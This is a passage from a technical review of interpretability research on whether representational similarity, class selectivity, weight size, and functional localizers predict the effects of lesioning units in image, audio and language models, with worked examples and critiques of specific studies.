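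where X contains all the inputs. This sum is 5 for the original network in the example, about 300 for the rescaled one, and 3 if the original network's unused unit 2 is silent. All the networks that minimise this sum for a given task have the same similarities between inputs, so among them RSA does track function. Noise in the inputs doesn't impose this constraint, and neither does the need to perform well on new data.

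Networks with the same function are guaranteed to have the same pattern of similarities only if they minimise the same quantity. Networks that minimise the total size of their weights also share a single pattern, but it can differ from the pattern in networks that minimise something else. Two networks with the same function can therefore still get an imperfect RSA score. Even when networks minimise the same quantity, this fixes only the distances between representations. Rotating a minimal linear network changes its units but gives another minimal network, so the lesion effects of single units remain arbitrary.

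Nonlinear functions generally prevent a network from compensating for such a rotation, but its units can still be changed in other ways without changing its output. In a network with ReLU units, Braun and colleagues add units with any incoming weights and no outgoing weights. These units can have any tuning and can change the layer's similarity to other layers, but lesioning them would have no effect. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Lesioning one copy would then remove only half the signal.

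In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. After training, the hidden activations clearly reflected the digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Ordinary training may therefore make the geometry of hidden activations reflect the network's function more closely than the mathematics requires, at least when the starting weights are small, as they were here.

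### When similar layers must support the same tasks

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similarity implies shared function if similarity is defined strictly enough. The definition starts with a set of allowed maps, such as rotations, or linear maps plus a constant. Two layers are similar if allowed maps can reconstruct each layer exactly from the other. Two similar layers can support the same tasks, provided that the correct answer depends only on the input and that applying two allowed maps in a row always gives another allowed map.

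The proof is based on stitching, in which a researcher can convert the first network's activations into the second's, pass them to the second network's later layers, and get the answer the second network would have given. Stitching has to work in both directions because one layer may contain all the information in the other and more.

Two layers can support the same task even if no map can reconstruct one from the other, since a task may need only some of the information in a layer. Suppose two classifiers both separate dogs from cats perfectly, but only one encodes the background. No map can reconstruct the background from the other.

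Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They scored each pair by how much of the variance in one layer a map could reconstruct from the other, using the lower score of the two directions. As this score approached 1, a stitched network became almost certain to keep more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs stitched well despite low similarity, as the theory allows. In networks without convolutional layers, RSA and CKA closely tracked the reconstruction score for maps that rotate and rescale a layer, with R² values of 0.91 and 0.94, respectively.

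This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two papers use "function" in different senses. Braun and colleagues mean the outputs that a network produces with its own weights, while Almudévar and Ortega mean the outputs that a suitable later stage could produce from the layer. In the table above, the original network and the one with new output weights have identical hidden layers, so they have the same function in the second sense even though their outputs differ.

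The proof also requires exact reconstruction, so a score close to 1 may not be enough. For example, the rescaled hidden layer in the table and a layer containing only its unit 2 can each reconstruct more than 99.99% of the variance in the other, but the smaller layer lacks the signal that the output needs. The experiments suggest that such cases are rare in the classifiers tested, but those classifiers all learned from labelled images, none was a transformer, and each comparison was between networks of the same broad type.

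The theorem guarantees very little about single-unit lesions. The original and rotated networks in the table are perfectly similar if rotations are allowed, yet their units have different lesion effects. Allowing only one-to-one pairings of units would rule out the rotation, but identical units can still have different lesion effects (last row of the table) because those effects also depend on later weights. A stitching map is more useful for translating a lesion from one network to another. A researcher can lesion a unit in the first network, pass the altered activations through the map, and check whether the second network's later layers lose the same ability.

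### Units shared between language models

The most encouraging evidence that similarity scores predict lesion effects comes from units with counterparts in other networks. Nandan and colleagues matched units across five copies of GPT-2 small, then lesioned the shared ones (those with an excess correlation above 0.5) by fixing them at zero. They measured the change in loss and the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

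Lesioning the shared units changed the predictions substantially, while lesioning the other units produced what Nandan and colleagues call "minimal change". The pattern held at all three points in training and with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. When they lesioned one layer at a time, the shared units in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

According to the paper, the comparison lesion included all the non-shared units, which is hard to believe. At the last checkpoint, about 5.7% of the 36,864 units were shared, or roughly 2,100, so the lesion would have zeroed about 34,800. That is 94% of the feed-forward units, whose weights make up more than 40% of the model's parameters. If zeroing them made almost no difference, an engineer could delete them without retraining and still have nearly the same model. By contrast, Pochinkov and colleagues found that lesioning only half the units inside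 Mistral 7B's attention heads clearly lowered its accuracy.

A plausible explanation is that Nandan and colleagues lesioned only a sample of the non-shared units, about as large as the shared group, and described it incorrectly. They call these units a control but don't mention matching the two groups for size. Alternatively, the lesion code may have contained an error.

If the groups were the same size, the result is good evidence that similarity between networks can help find units that matter. Nandan and colleagues chose the shared units by their correlations alone, so they couldn't have favoured units with large lesion effects. The result would also fit Yamins and Nayebi's theorem that, under some conditions, the units a task uses must match across networks. If the comparison did include all the other units, the finding is so surprising that someone should repeat it before anyone relies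 on it.

Even with groups of equal size, the result would not show that each shared unit is necessary. Gurnee and colleagues found that many shared units have near-duplicates in the same network. Lesioning all the shared units at once removes these duplicates too, whereas lesioning a random sample of other units would probably leave more duplicates of the lesioned units intact. A minority of the shared units could also account for much of the damage, because the effect in the first layer is large.

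A more convincing test would compare the effects of lesioning the shared units in each layer with those of lesioning matched random sets of other units. The researcher could also lesion units individually and correlate each unit's effect with its excess correlation. This would give an R² for similarity between networks, which could be compared with the 0.03 that Prokott and Fleming found for similarity to known features.

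## Whether class-selective units are necessary

Class selectivity can be measured from a unit's activations and the class labels alone, whereas choosing units by similarity requires something to compare them with, such as a known feature or another network. Researchers have tested whether image classifiers need their class-selective units, for example whether a unit that responds far more to dogs than to anything else is necessary for recognising dogs. They reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured different kinds of harm from lesioning.

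### The selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index inspired by those neuroscientists use. The researcher averages a unit's activation over the photographs of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average, and μ_rest is the mean activation across all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Suppose a unit in a ten-class network has an average activation of 9 for dogs, 5 for cats, 4 for horses, 3 for deer and 1 for each of the other six classes. The nine classes other than dogs average 2, so the unit's selectivity is (9 − 2)/(9 + 2), or 0.64. Selectivity ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The formula requires activations that are never negative, as in units that replace negative totals with zero.

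The index can be a poor guide to what a unit tells the network. Here are three invented units, again with ten classes, six of them animals and four of them vehicles:

| Unit | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Outputs 5 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle | 0.29 |
| Outputs 0 for dogs and 5 for everything else | 0.06 |
| Outputs 10 for one dog photograph in 100 and 0 for everything else | 1 |

The animal unit separates animals from vehicles perfectly, and the unit that is silent for dogs separates dogs from everything else, but both get low scores. The unit with the perfect score misses 99% of dogs. Martin (2021) warns in *Selectivity in Neural Networks* that the index can be high for units that miss much of their class or often respond to other classes. This problem gets worse with more classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them and to nothing else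 has an index of 0.98.

### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity with the effect of lesioning it in three networks: a small one for MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They fixed each unit at zero in turn and measured the change in test loss.

For MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and lesion effect was 0.095, so selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so lesioning more selective units tended to have smaller effects. On ImageNet, lesioning highly selective units did no more harm than lesioning others. The results were similar when selectivity was measured with mutual information, which also reflects information a unit carries about several classes.

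The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 partly depends on where the units are. Selectivity increases with depth, while lesions do more harm in early layers. Pooling all the layers can therefore produce a negative correlation even if selectivity makes no difference within any of them. Martin's results for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network illustrate the problem:

| Layer | Units | Mean selectivity | Mean fall in accuracy | Mean fall in the worst-hit class |
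|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 1% | 7% |
| Convolutional 2 | 32 | 0.09 | 3% | 18% |
| Convolutional 3 | 64 | 0.10 | 0% | 6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 64 | 0.16 | 1% | 7% |
| Fully connected | 512 | 0.55 | 0% | 1% |

Across all 704 units, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm to overall accuracy from removing it was −0.43, almost the same as Morcos and colleagues found. But most of the units are in the last layer, where they are highly selective and removing one barely affects accuracy. Martin suggests that early units matter more because they detect simple features that many classes share, and because each unit makes up a larger share of a narrow layer's capacity.

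Depth doesn't fully explain the correlation, because when Morcos and colleagues calculated it separately for each layer, they still found a negative relationship in early layers, though none in later ones.

Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units may harm a network. Part of their evidence was that networks trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activations, had units that were less selective and withstood cumulative lesions better. However, batch normalization changes much else about training, so lower selectivity may not be why these networks were more robust. Morcos and colleagues also cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

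### Harm to a single class

A unit that helps with only one class out of hundreds can't raise average accuracy much. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured how much each lesion lowered the accuracy of each class. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene from the Places dataset. Lesioning a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

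The test set had 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in total, so the reported figures work out as follows:

| Class | Net loss of correct answers | Contribution to the overall drop |
|---|---|---|
| Youth hostel | 46 of 200 | 0.063 points |
| Bedroom | 30 of 200 | 0.041 points |
| The other 363 classes | 70 of 72,600 | 0.096 points |
| All classes | 146 of 73,000 | 0.2 points |

Two classes account for about half of the net loss, while the others lose an average of one photograph for every five classes. The split is approximate because the accuracies are rounded, and the true overall loss could be between about 73 and 219 photographs.

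As with the bed unit, lesioning other units reduced accuracy on particular classes. Zhou and colleagues report a 50% drop in the network's accuracy on waterfalls after lesioning a unit that responded to them. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the single-unit lesions lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

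The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes is always partly noise, because some classes lose more than others by chance. Suppose a lesion has no real effect on any class but flips 5% of the answers between correct and incorrect, with either direction equally likely. The change in each class then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the worst-hit class typically loses about 5 points. If a researcher also picks the most striking of 256 such units, the worst loss rises to about 7 points. The bed unit's loss of 23 points is far larger, so chance can't explain it, but a loss of 5 points in the worst-hit class would be very little evidence of a real effect.

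The same calculation is less reassuring for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test photographs for each. If a harmless lesion changes 5% of the answers, the worst-hit class would typically have five or six fewer photographs classified correctly, a drop of 10 to 12 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues addressed much of this problem with a control that removed a random direction instead of a unit. They rotated a layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated the activations back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than the worst-hit class did after unit lesions. Both figures are maxima over the same classes, so they are subject to the same kind of luck. Units therefore carry more class-specific information than random directions do.

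Another experiment gives weaker support. For one class at a time, the researchers repeatedly lesioned the unit whose removal most reduced that class's accuracy. Removing five units lowered accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets made a negligible difference. If the researchers chose the units using the same 200 photographs they used to measure the damage, some of the measured drop is due to chance. Assuming, as above, that 5% of answers change, picking the worst of 256 harmless units would appear to lower a class's accuracy by about 4 points at the first step alone. Comparing with random sets doesn't correct for this, because the researchers didn't select those sets for their effects.

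### How well selectivity predicts the harmed class

Some selective units can matter to particular classes without selectivity being a good way to find them. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a good predictor of how much removing a unit harms the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues, who include Morcos, reply that the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.22. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

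Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class a lesion would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional layer of three copies of the network, using each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, and tested it on two other copies. It predicted the right class for 38.08% of units. Using the unit's correlation with each class's predicted probability gave 38.28%, and using its match to 1,198 labelled visual concepts gave 38.67%. They describe the concepts as the best predictor, but the results are too close to support this. The two test layers have 512 units in total, so the three results correspond to 195, 196 and 198 correct predictions.

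An accuracy of 38% is far better than the 0.3% expected from guessing evenly among the classes. Always predicting the class that lesions harm most often would be a harder baseline to beat. On the other hand, when a lesion barely affects any class, the class it harms most is largely determined by chance, so no predictor could reliably identify it.

Martin repeated the comparison in the small CIFAR-10 network and found that the most selective class was rarely the one a lesion harmed most. Removing the units that mattered most to a class also tended to do the most damage overall, so those units weren't specialised. This overlap is partly due to the network having only ten classes. A 20-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points with ten classes, but by only 0.05 points with 365. Overall accuracy therefore reflects harm to a single class much more closely when there are few classes.

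Even when selectivity correctly predicts what a lesion will affect, it may not predict the size of the effect. Martin describes an experiment in which Bowers and colleagues lesioned 33 units, each highly selective for a particular letter, in networks that recalled lists of words. The lesions lowered accuracy by at most 2% on words without the unit's letter and by an average of 25% on words with it. But two of the lesions made the network fail on every word with the letter, and eight had no effect.

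### Training networks with less selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean covers every layer except the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. If α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

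| Network and dataset | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | about −2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | about −1 point |

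Increasing selectivity did more harm. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, even the smallest increase significantly lowered accuracy, and a large one reduced it from about 52% to 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good performance. "Necessary" here means that a network couldn't perform well without learning selective units, whereas in a lesion study it means that a particular trained network performs worse without a particular unit.

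Both kinds of result can be true, because a trained network can depend on a unit that it didn't have to learn. Suppose classifier A, trained in the usual way, has a dog unit, and removing that unit lowers the classifier's accuracy on dogs by 40 points. Classifier B, trained with the penalty, spreads the same information over many units and is just as accurate. Classifier B shows that a network can recognise dogs without a dog unit, but classifier A still depends on its own. Leavitt and Morcos therefore don't refute the finding by Zhou and colleagues that lesioning the bed unit harms the recognition of youth hostels, though that finding can't show that every network needs a bed unit to recognise them.

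Leavitt and Morcos designed their experiment this way because a lesion removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, and because redundancy can hide the effect of removing it. But their method changes the whole network, so the 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet may come partly from some other effect of the penalty.

A network with low mean selectivity can also still contain a few highly selective units. Reducing the CIFAR-10 network's mean selectivity of 0.22 by a factor of 2.5 leaves about 0.09, so roughly 9% of the units could still have a selectivity of 1 if the rest had none. After a reduction by a factor of 20, at most about 1% could. The larger reduction is therefore better evidence that the network doesn't need such units, even though it lowers accuracy somewhat.

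The penalised networks might also have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of them, where the index wouldn't detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the directions with the highest selectivity. These became less selective too as the penalty increased, so the networks hadn't simply rotated their representations. But in the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity found was very similar at every penalty strength, so the networks seem to have kept class-selective directions there even when their single units were less selective.

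Other training choices can affect how much a network depends on one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, lesions in that layer did much less harm to the worst-hit class, while lesions in the layer before it did more.

Class selectivity may be the wrong kind of selectivity to measure in many layers. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's finding that lesioning units with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle did more harm than lesioning units with a weak preference. Many classes can use an edge detector, so a unit can be highly selective for a feature and still have a low class-selectivity index.

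### Selectivity combined with activity

The selectivity index ignores how active a unit is. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 2 for other classes has the same score as one that averages 0.09 and 0.02, although fixing the weaker unit at zero usually has much less effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether accounting for activity would identify the units that matter.

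The researchers studied four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each target class, they sorted a layer's units by selectivity and by average activation, and divided them into a 4 × 4 grid with the same number of units in each cell. They then lesioned one cell at a time by setting its units to zero. To measure the damage, they ranked all the classes by the network's output and counted how many places the correct class fell. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in the other networks.

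In all four networks, lesioning the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage on average. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells had much effect. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, some others mattered too, particularly the highly active ones in MobileNetV2. The size and location of the damage also varied between classes. Lesioning the top cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but no lesion moved "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60.

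Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier correlations were weak because selective units include both active ones that matter and quiet ones that don't. This is plausible, but their result depends partly on their definitions. They measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average activation for the target class and for other classes, whereas the index divides that difference by the sum of the two averages. A quiet unit can't have a large difference, so their measure partly reflects activity. They also fixed units only at zero, which makes active units look more important. Fixing the same units at their means would show how much of the damage comes from losing information about the class.

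They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the class from activations, on each unit. Probes worked well both on units that were much more active for the target class and on units that were much more active for other classes. But lesioning the units that were more active for other classes had no effect on recognition of the target. A researcher who used probes to choose units would therefore pick many that could apparently be removed without harming recognition of the target.

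Those lesions may have seemed harmless because units that respond most to other classes are already fairly inactive when the photograph shows a bookcase, so setting them to zero changes little. These units might stop the network from answering "bookcase" on other photographs. If so, the lesions would cause false "bookcase" answers on those photographs, and a score based only on photographs of bookcases would not count them.

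### Weight size as a predictor

Another way to predict a unit's lesion effect is to use its weights, which requires no photographs. The usual measure is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights. Engineers use it to decide which units to delete when shrinking a network.

In the Places network, the L1 norm (summed absolute weight) was the only attribute Zhou and colleagues tested that predicted greater harm to overall accuracy, and it also predicted harm to the worst-hit class. Barrett and colleagues describe it as one of the best known signals of a feature map's importance. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and the L1 norm in their ImageNet network, and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network, which may help to explain why selectivity predicted harm so poorly.

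Large incoming weights often produce large activations, which a lesion sets to zero. But larger incoming weights don't change a unit's lesion effect if its outgoing weights shrink to match, as in the rescaled network in the previous section. The norm of the incoming weights can therefore predict lesion effects only if training tends to keep the scales of different units comparable.

A better estimate includes the unit's influence on later layers. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) estimates how much fixing a unit at its mean would change a class's output:

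estimated effect = |slope × (activation − mean activation)|

The slope measures how fast the class's output changes as the unit's activation changes. Neither the selectivity index nor the L1 norm of the incoming weights includes it. The paper uses the estimate to find the 50 units that matter most for each class in an image transformer, and only then measures how selective they are. This order can reveal important units with low selectivity.

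In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight, one connection between units, so their results need not contradict the earlier findings about weight size. They ranked all the weights in three image classifiers by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, which is low but still 2.5 times the 10% expected by chance.

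The ranking by accuracy is also very noisy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their test sets had 6,000 images, so the smallest possible change in accuracy is 0.017 percentage points, while a network such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Millions of weights must therefore tie, and their order within a tie is arbitrary.

In other experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the largest weights do matter as a group. Adding a small constant to the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. They also set the largest 10% to zero and kept them there while retraining the rest. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, but recovered when any other tenth was removed instead. When Chen and colleagues divided the largest tenth more finely, only removing a narrow band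 around the top 0.1% caused lasting damage.

Chen and colleagues suggest that lost capacity may partly explain the failure to recover. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because 90% of the weights were still free to change, and Barrett and colleagues cite studies that removed over 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss. The lesion may instead have left the network in a state it couldn't recover from in 20 rounds of retraining. Either way, the study doesn't test the L1 norm of whole units, which adds up many weights at once.

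### What newer work on transformers adds

Most of the evidence on class selectivity dates from 2018 to 2022 and comes from convolutional image classifiers that are small by current standards. Language models have no fixed set of classes in the same sense, and the selectivity index often fails for them. Their units can have negative activations, so a unit that averages 2 for one kind of text and −1 for all others would get a selectivity of 3, though the index is meant to have a maximum of 1. Researchers therefore use other measures of preference.

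Single-unit effects may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) lesioned feed-forward units in a language model that has 250,880 of them, and measured the change in loss on the model's written reasoning. The median effect was 0.000024, below the noise level of 0.0001 found with a sham lesion that disturbed the model about as much as rounding errors do. Rankings of the units from two separate halves of the text had a correlation of only 0.059.

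That figure limits how well anything could predict the measured lesion effects. The standard formula for doubling the amount of data raises 0.059 to 2 × 0.059/(1 + 0.059), or about 0.11. Even a perfect predictor of the true effects would then have an expected correlation with the measured ones of only about √0.11, or 0.33. A near-zero correlation between selectivity and single-unit lesion effects in such a model would therefore be weak evidence that selectivity doesn't matter. The same check would help interpret the correlation of 0.095 that Morcos and colleagues found for MNIST.

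Averages can hide specific harm in language models, as they did in the Places network. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied directions in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. The model had to choose the right one of two names, and the study measured how much higher it scored the right name than the wrong one. Removing a single direction lowered this margin by an average of 0.67 when the right answer was the direction's preferred name, but had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing 15 of these directions lowered the margin over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% correctly. The directions were found with a sparse autoencoder, so the result doesn't show that any single unit is specialised for a name.

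Uneven classes make the problem worse. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested units selective for roles in a sentence, such as who performs an action and where it happens. Locations made up only 5.6% of the examples, so a 20-point fall confined to them would lower a weighted average by about 1.1 points. The paper therefore recommends looking at the effect on each role. Its results are hard to interpret because the intact models scored below 8% and each figure comes from a single training run. The paper also lesioned the units before further training, so the models could adapt. Like Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, this tests whether a model can learn the task without the units rather than whether a trained model uses them.

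Probes and lesions also give mismatched results in transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used a probe to select 53 to 92 units in the language model BERT that help to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. Fixing these units at their mean activations lowered detection accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 points for five of the six text generators tested, which was within the noise. However, the detector was another probe that read all 9,216 recorded units, and the lesion changed only the recorded activations. The result therefore shows that the second probe did not need the selected units, but it does not test whether BERT itself uses them.

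*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from switching off 28 units, about 0.006% of those in a language model. Each unit had a score for its impact on the model's processing. Switching off units with high average scores, or units chosen at random, had almost no effect. But performance fell by 17.8% when the 28 units were those whose scores differed most between random text and questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Preference for the task therefore identified important units that average impact missed. Because the scores estimated impact rather than measuring activation alone, this result better supports combining selectivity with impact than using selectivity by itself.

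Li and Subramani also used estimated effects to choose the task-specific sets of feed-forward units they lesioned, described earlier. Lesioning a task's own set lowered accuracy more than lesioning random sets did. The difference averaged about half of the intact model's accuracy, whether they fixed the units at zero or at their means. The gap between a task's own set and the sets chosen for other tasks was wider with the means than with zero, at 36.1 points, so the specialised effect doesn't depend on forcing active units to an unusual value.

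## Lesioning groups of units that respond to one kind of input

Neuroscientists often look for specialised parts of the brain by finding which parts respond more to one kind of input than to another, a procedure they call a functional localizer. Researchers now apply this procedure to trained networks, where they can lesion every unit it finds. A group lesion can reveal effects that single lesions miss, because it removes a unit's near-duplicates along with the unit. However, it can't show which units in the group are necessary.

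### How a functional localizer works

To look for units specialised for dogs in the small image classifier, a researcher would follow five steps:

1. Choose two sets of inputs that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible, such as 100 photographs of dogs and 100 of airplanes.
2. Record each unit's activations and test whether its average differs between the two sets.
3. Set a threshold and keep the units that pass it.
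4. Lesion all these units at once and measure performance on new photographs.
5. Lesion random groups of the same size for comparison.

The usual test in step 2 is a t test. In Welch's version, which allows the two sets to vary by different amounts,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the unit's average activation for a set, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of photographs. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 2 for airplanes, with a standard deviation of 2 for both, has a t of 3.5. Unlike the selectivity index, t accounts for variation between photographs and works for negative activations. But it ignores how active the unit is. A unit that averages 0.30 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.1, also has a t of 3.5, though its averages differ by only a twentieth as much.

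The threshold can be a significance level, a minimum ratio between the two averages, or a fixed share of the units, such as the 1% with the highest t. A fixed share makes groups easy to compare across networks, but it produces a group even if no unit is specialised.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. As in similarity analysis, any other difference between the sets, such as grass behind the dogs, also affects the result. The localizer also misses units that respond equally to both sets, even if the network needs them to recognise dogs. It therefore finds only units that respond differently to the two sets, which may be a small part of what a task requires.

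### What a double dissociation can and can't prove

Comparing lesions of a group of units with lesions of random units can't show that the group matters more for one kind of input than for others. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), for example, compares lesions of "key" and random units in the language model Llama-3. Lesioning the key units for adjectives changed the part-of-speech tag of 59.2% of adjectives, compared with 4.1% for random units. For verbs, the figures were 46.3% and 4.5%. These comparisons don't rule out that the adjective units matter just as much for verbs.

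The double dissociation described earlier for single units can also be tested with groups. Lesioning group 1 must impair task X but not task Y, and lesioning group 2 must impair task Y but not task X.

However, a double dissociation doesn't prove that either group carries information about its task. Suppose a network calculates a score by taking a signal from other units, adding unit 1's output and subtracting unit 2's. It answers "dog" if the score is above zero. The signal is 3 for dogs and −3 for airplanes. Unit 1 outputs 5.1 for dogs and 5.0 for airplanes, while unit 2 outputs 5.0 for dogs and 5.1 for airplanes.

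| Lesion | Score for dogs | Score for airplanes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | −3.1 | Both correct |
| Unit 1 at zero | −2.0 | −8.1 | Only airplanes correct |
| Unit 2 at zero | 8.1 | 2.0 | Only dogs correct |
| Either unit at its mean | about 3.05 | about −3.05 | Both correct |

A localizer would label unit 1 a dog unit and unit 2 an airplane unit, because their small preferences are perfectly consistent. Fixing them at zero then produces a perfect double dissociation. Fixing them at their means instead shows that almost all the information comes from other units, and that the zero lesions only upset the balance between two nearly constant values.

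Even when a double dissociation does come from lost information, it doesn't show what that information is. Dogs and airplanes differ in shape, background and texture, so a researcher needs more tasks to find out which difference matters. A double dissociation also doesn't show that the groups are self-contained modules, since both tasks may depend on many units outside both groups.

### Faces, scenes, bodies and words in an image network

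Neuroscientists have long debated whether brain regions that respond to faces or scenes are separate modules or parts of one general code. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for similar specialisation in a network that never received category labels. They trained an AlexNet on ImageNet to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph while keeping its output dimensions as independent as possible.

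Their localizer used images that neuroscientists had used to find such regions in people. In each layer, they ran t tests, corrected for the number of tests, to find separate groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In layer fc6, 35.7% of the units belonged to one of the four groups, and their preferences carried over to a separate set of 400 images. An untrained network had 14.6%, but its preferences were weaker and didn't carry over to the separate set.

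To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last hidden layer of the frozen network. The correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions 61.5% of the time. They then set one group of units to zero throughout the network and measured how recognition changed for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Lesioning the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes it affected most. Lesioning the scene units raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. The other groups showed similar dissociations. Over all 1,000 classes, the correlation between the effects of two lesions averaged 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21.

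Prince and colleagues chose the worst-hit classes using one set of photographs and measured the damage using another, so luck with particular photographs can't explain the 53.2 points. But choosing classes by their deficits makes a dissociation easier to find, because any two strong lesions with unrelated effects would each have their own worst-hit classes, whatever the units responded to. They therefore also needed to connect the deficits to the units' tuning.

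They did this by comparing each class's average activation of a group with the change in its accuracy after the lesion. For face units, the correlation was −0.61. It is negative because accuracy fell further for classes that activated the face units more. The result held under several variations:

| Face units lesioned | Correlation between activation and change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| All units that passed the t test | −0.61 |
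| Units at least twice as active for faces as for each other category | −0.61 |
| The most selective 1% in each layer | −0.54 |
| Only those in layer fc6, after its nonlinear function | −0.60 |

Activation therefore accounts for about 37% of the variation in deficits when all the face units are lesioned, and 29% for the top 1%. For random groups with the same number of units in each layer, the correlation was close to zero.

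This result is much stronger than most single-unit results for class selectivity. However, as in the study by Hayne and colleagues, some of the relationship may come from fixing the units at zero. Random groups don't fully control for this. They mix units with different preferences, so their average activation probably varies little between classes. Fixing the face units at their mean activations would be a better test.

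Prince and colleagues also tested whether face units in different layers work together. They silenced the face units in the five convolutional layers and measured activations in the next layer, fc6, which they left intact. Its response to faces fell strongly compared with its response to other images, and the same pattern held when they silenced the units for bodies, scenes or words. The earlier selective units therefore contribute to the selectivity in fc6, though they may not be its only source.

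The deficits also show that a localizer's label can be misleading. ImageNet has no "face" class, and the face lesion most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. The word lesion impaired recognition of padlocks and wallets, but also of insects. Prince and colleagues suggest that thin-lined objects such as insects might share features with letters. The label "word units" may therefore fit the units' responses to the localizer images without describing what the units contribute to the network.

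### Class-specific units in an audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, used a different kind of localizer on an audio model trained without labels. Instead of comparing two sets of sounds, they compared all the classes in a dataset at once. For each of the model's 36,864 units, they calculated how often it was active for clips of each class, divided these rates by their sum to give a share p for each class, and computed the entropy:

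entropy = −Σ p log p

With ten music genres, a unit that is active equally often for all ten has an entropy of 2.30. A unit active equally often for only two has an entropy of 0.69, and a unit active for only one has an entropy of 0. Like the selectivity index, entropy doesn't depend on how often the unit is active overall, so Kawamura and colleagues first removed the 5% of units with the least activity. They then kept the lowest 1% by entropy for most datasets and the lowest 2% for two with more varied classes. Finally, they selected units that were active especially often for a class.

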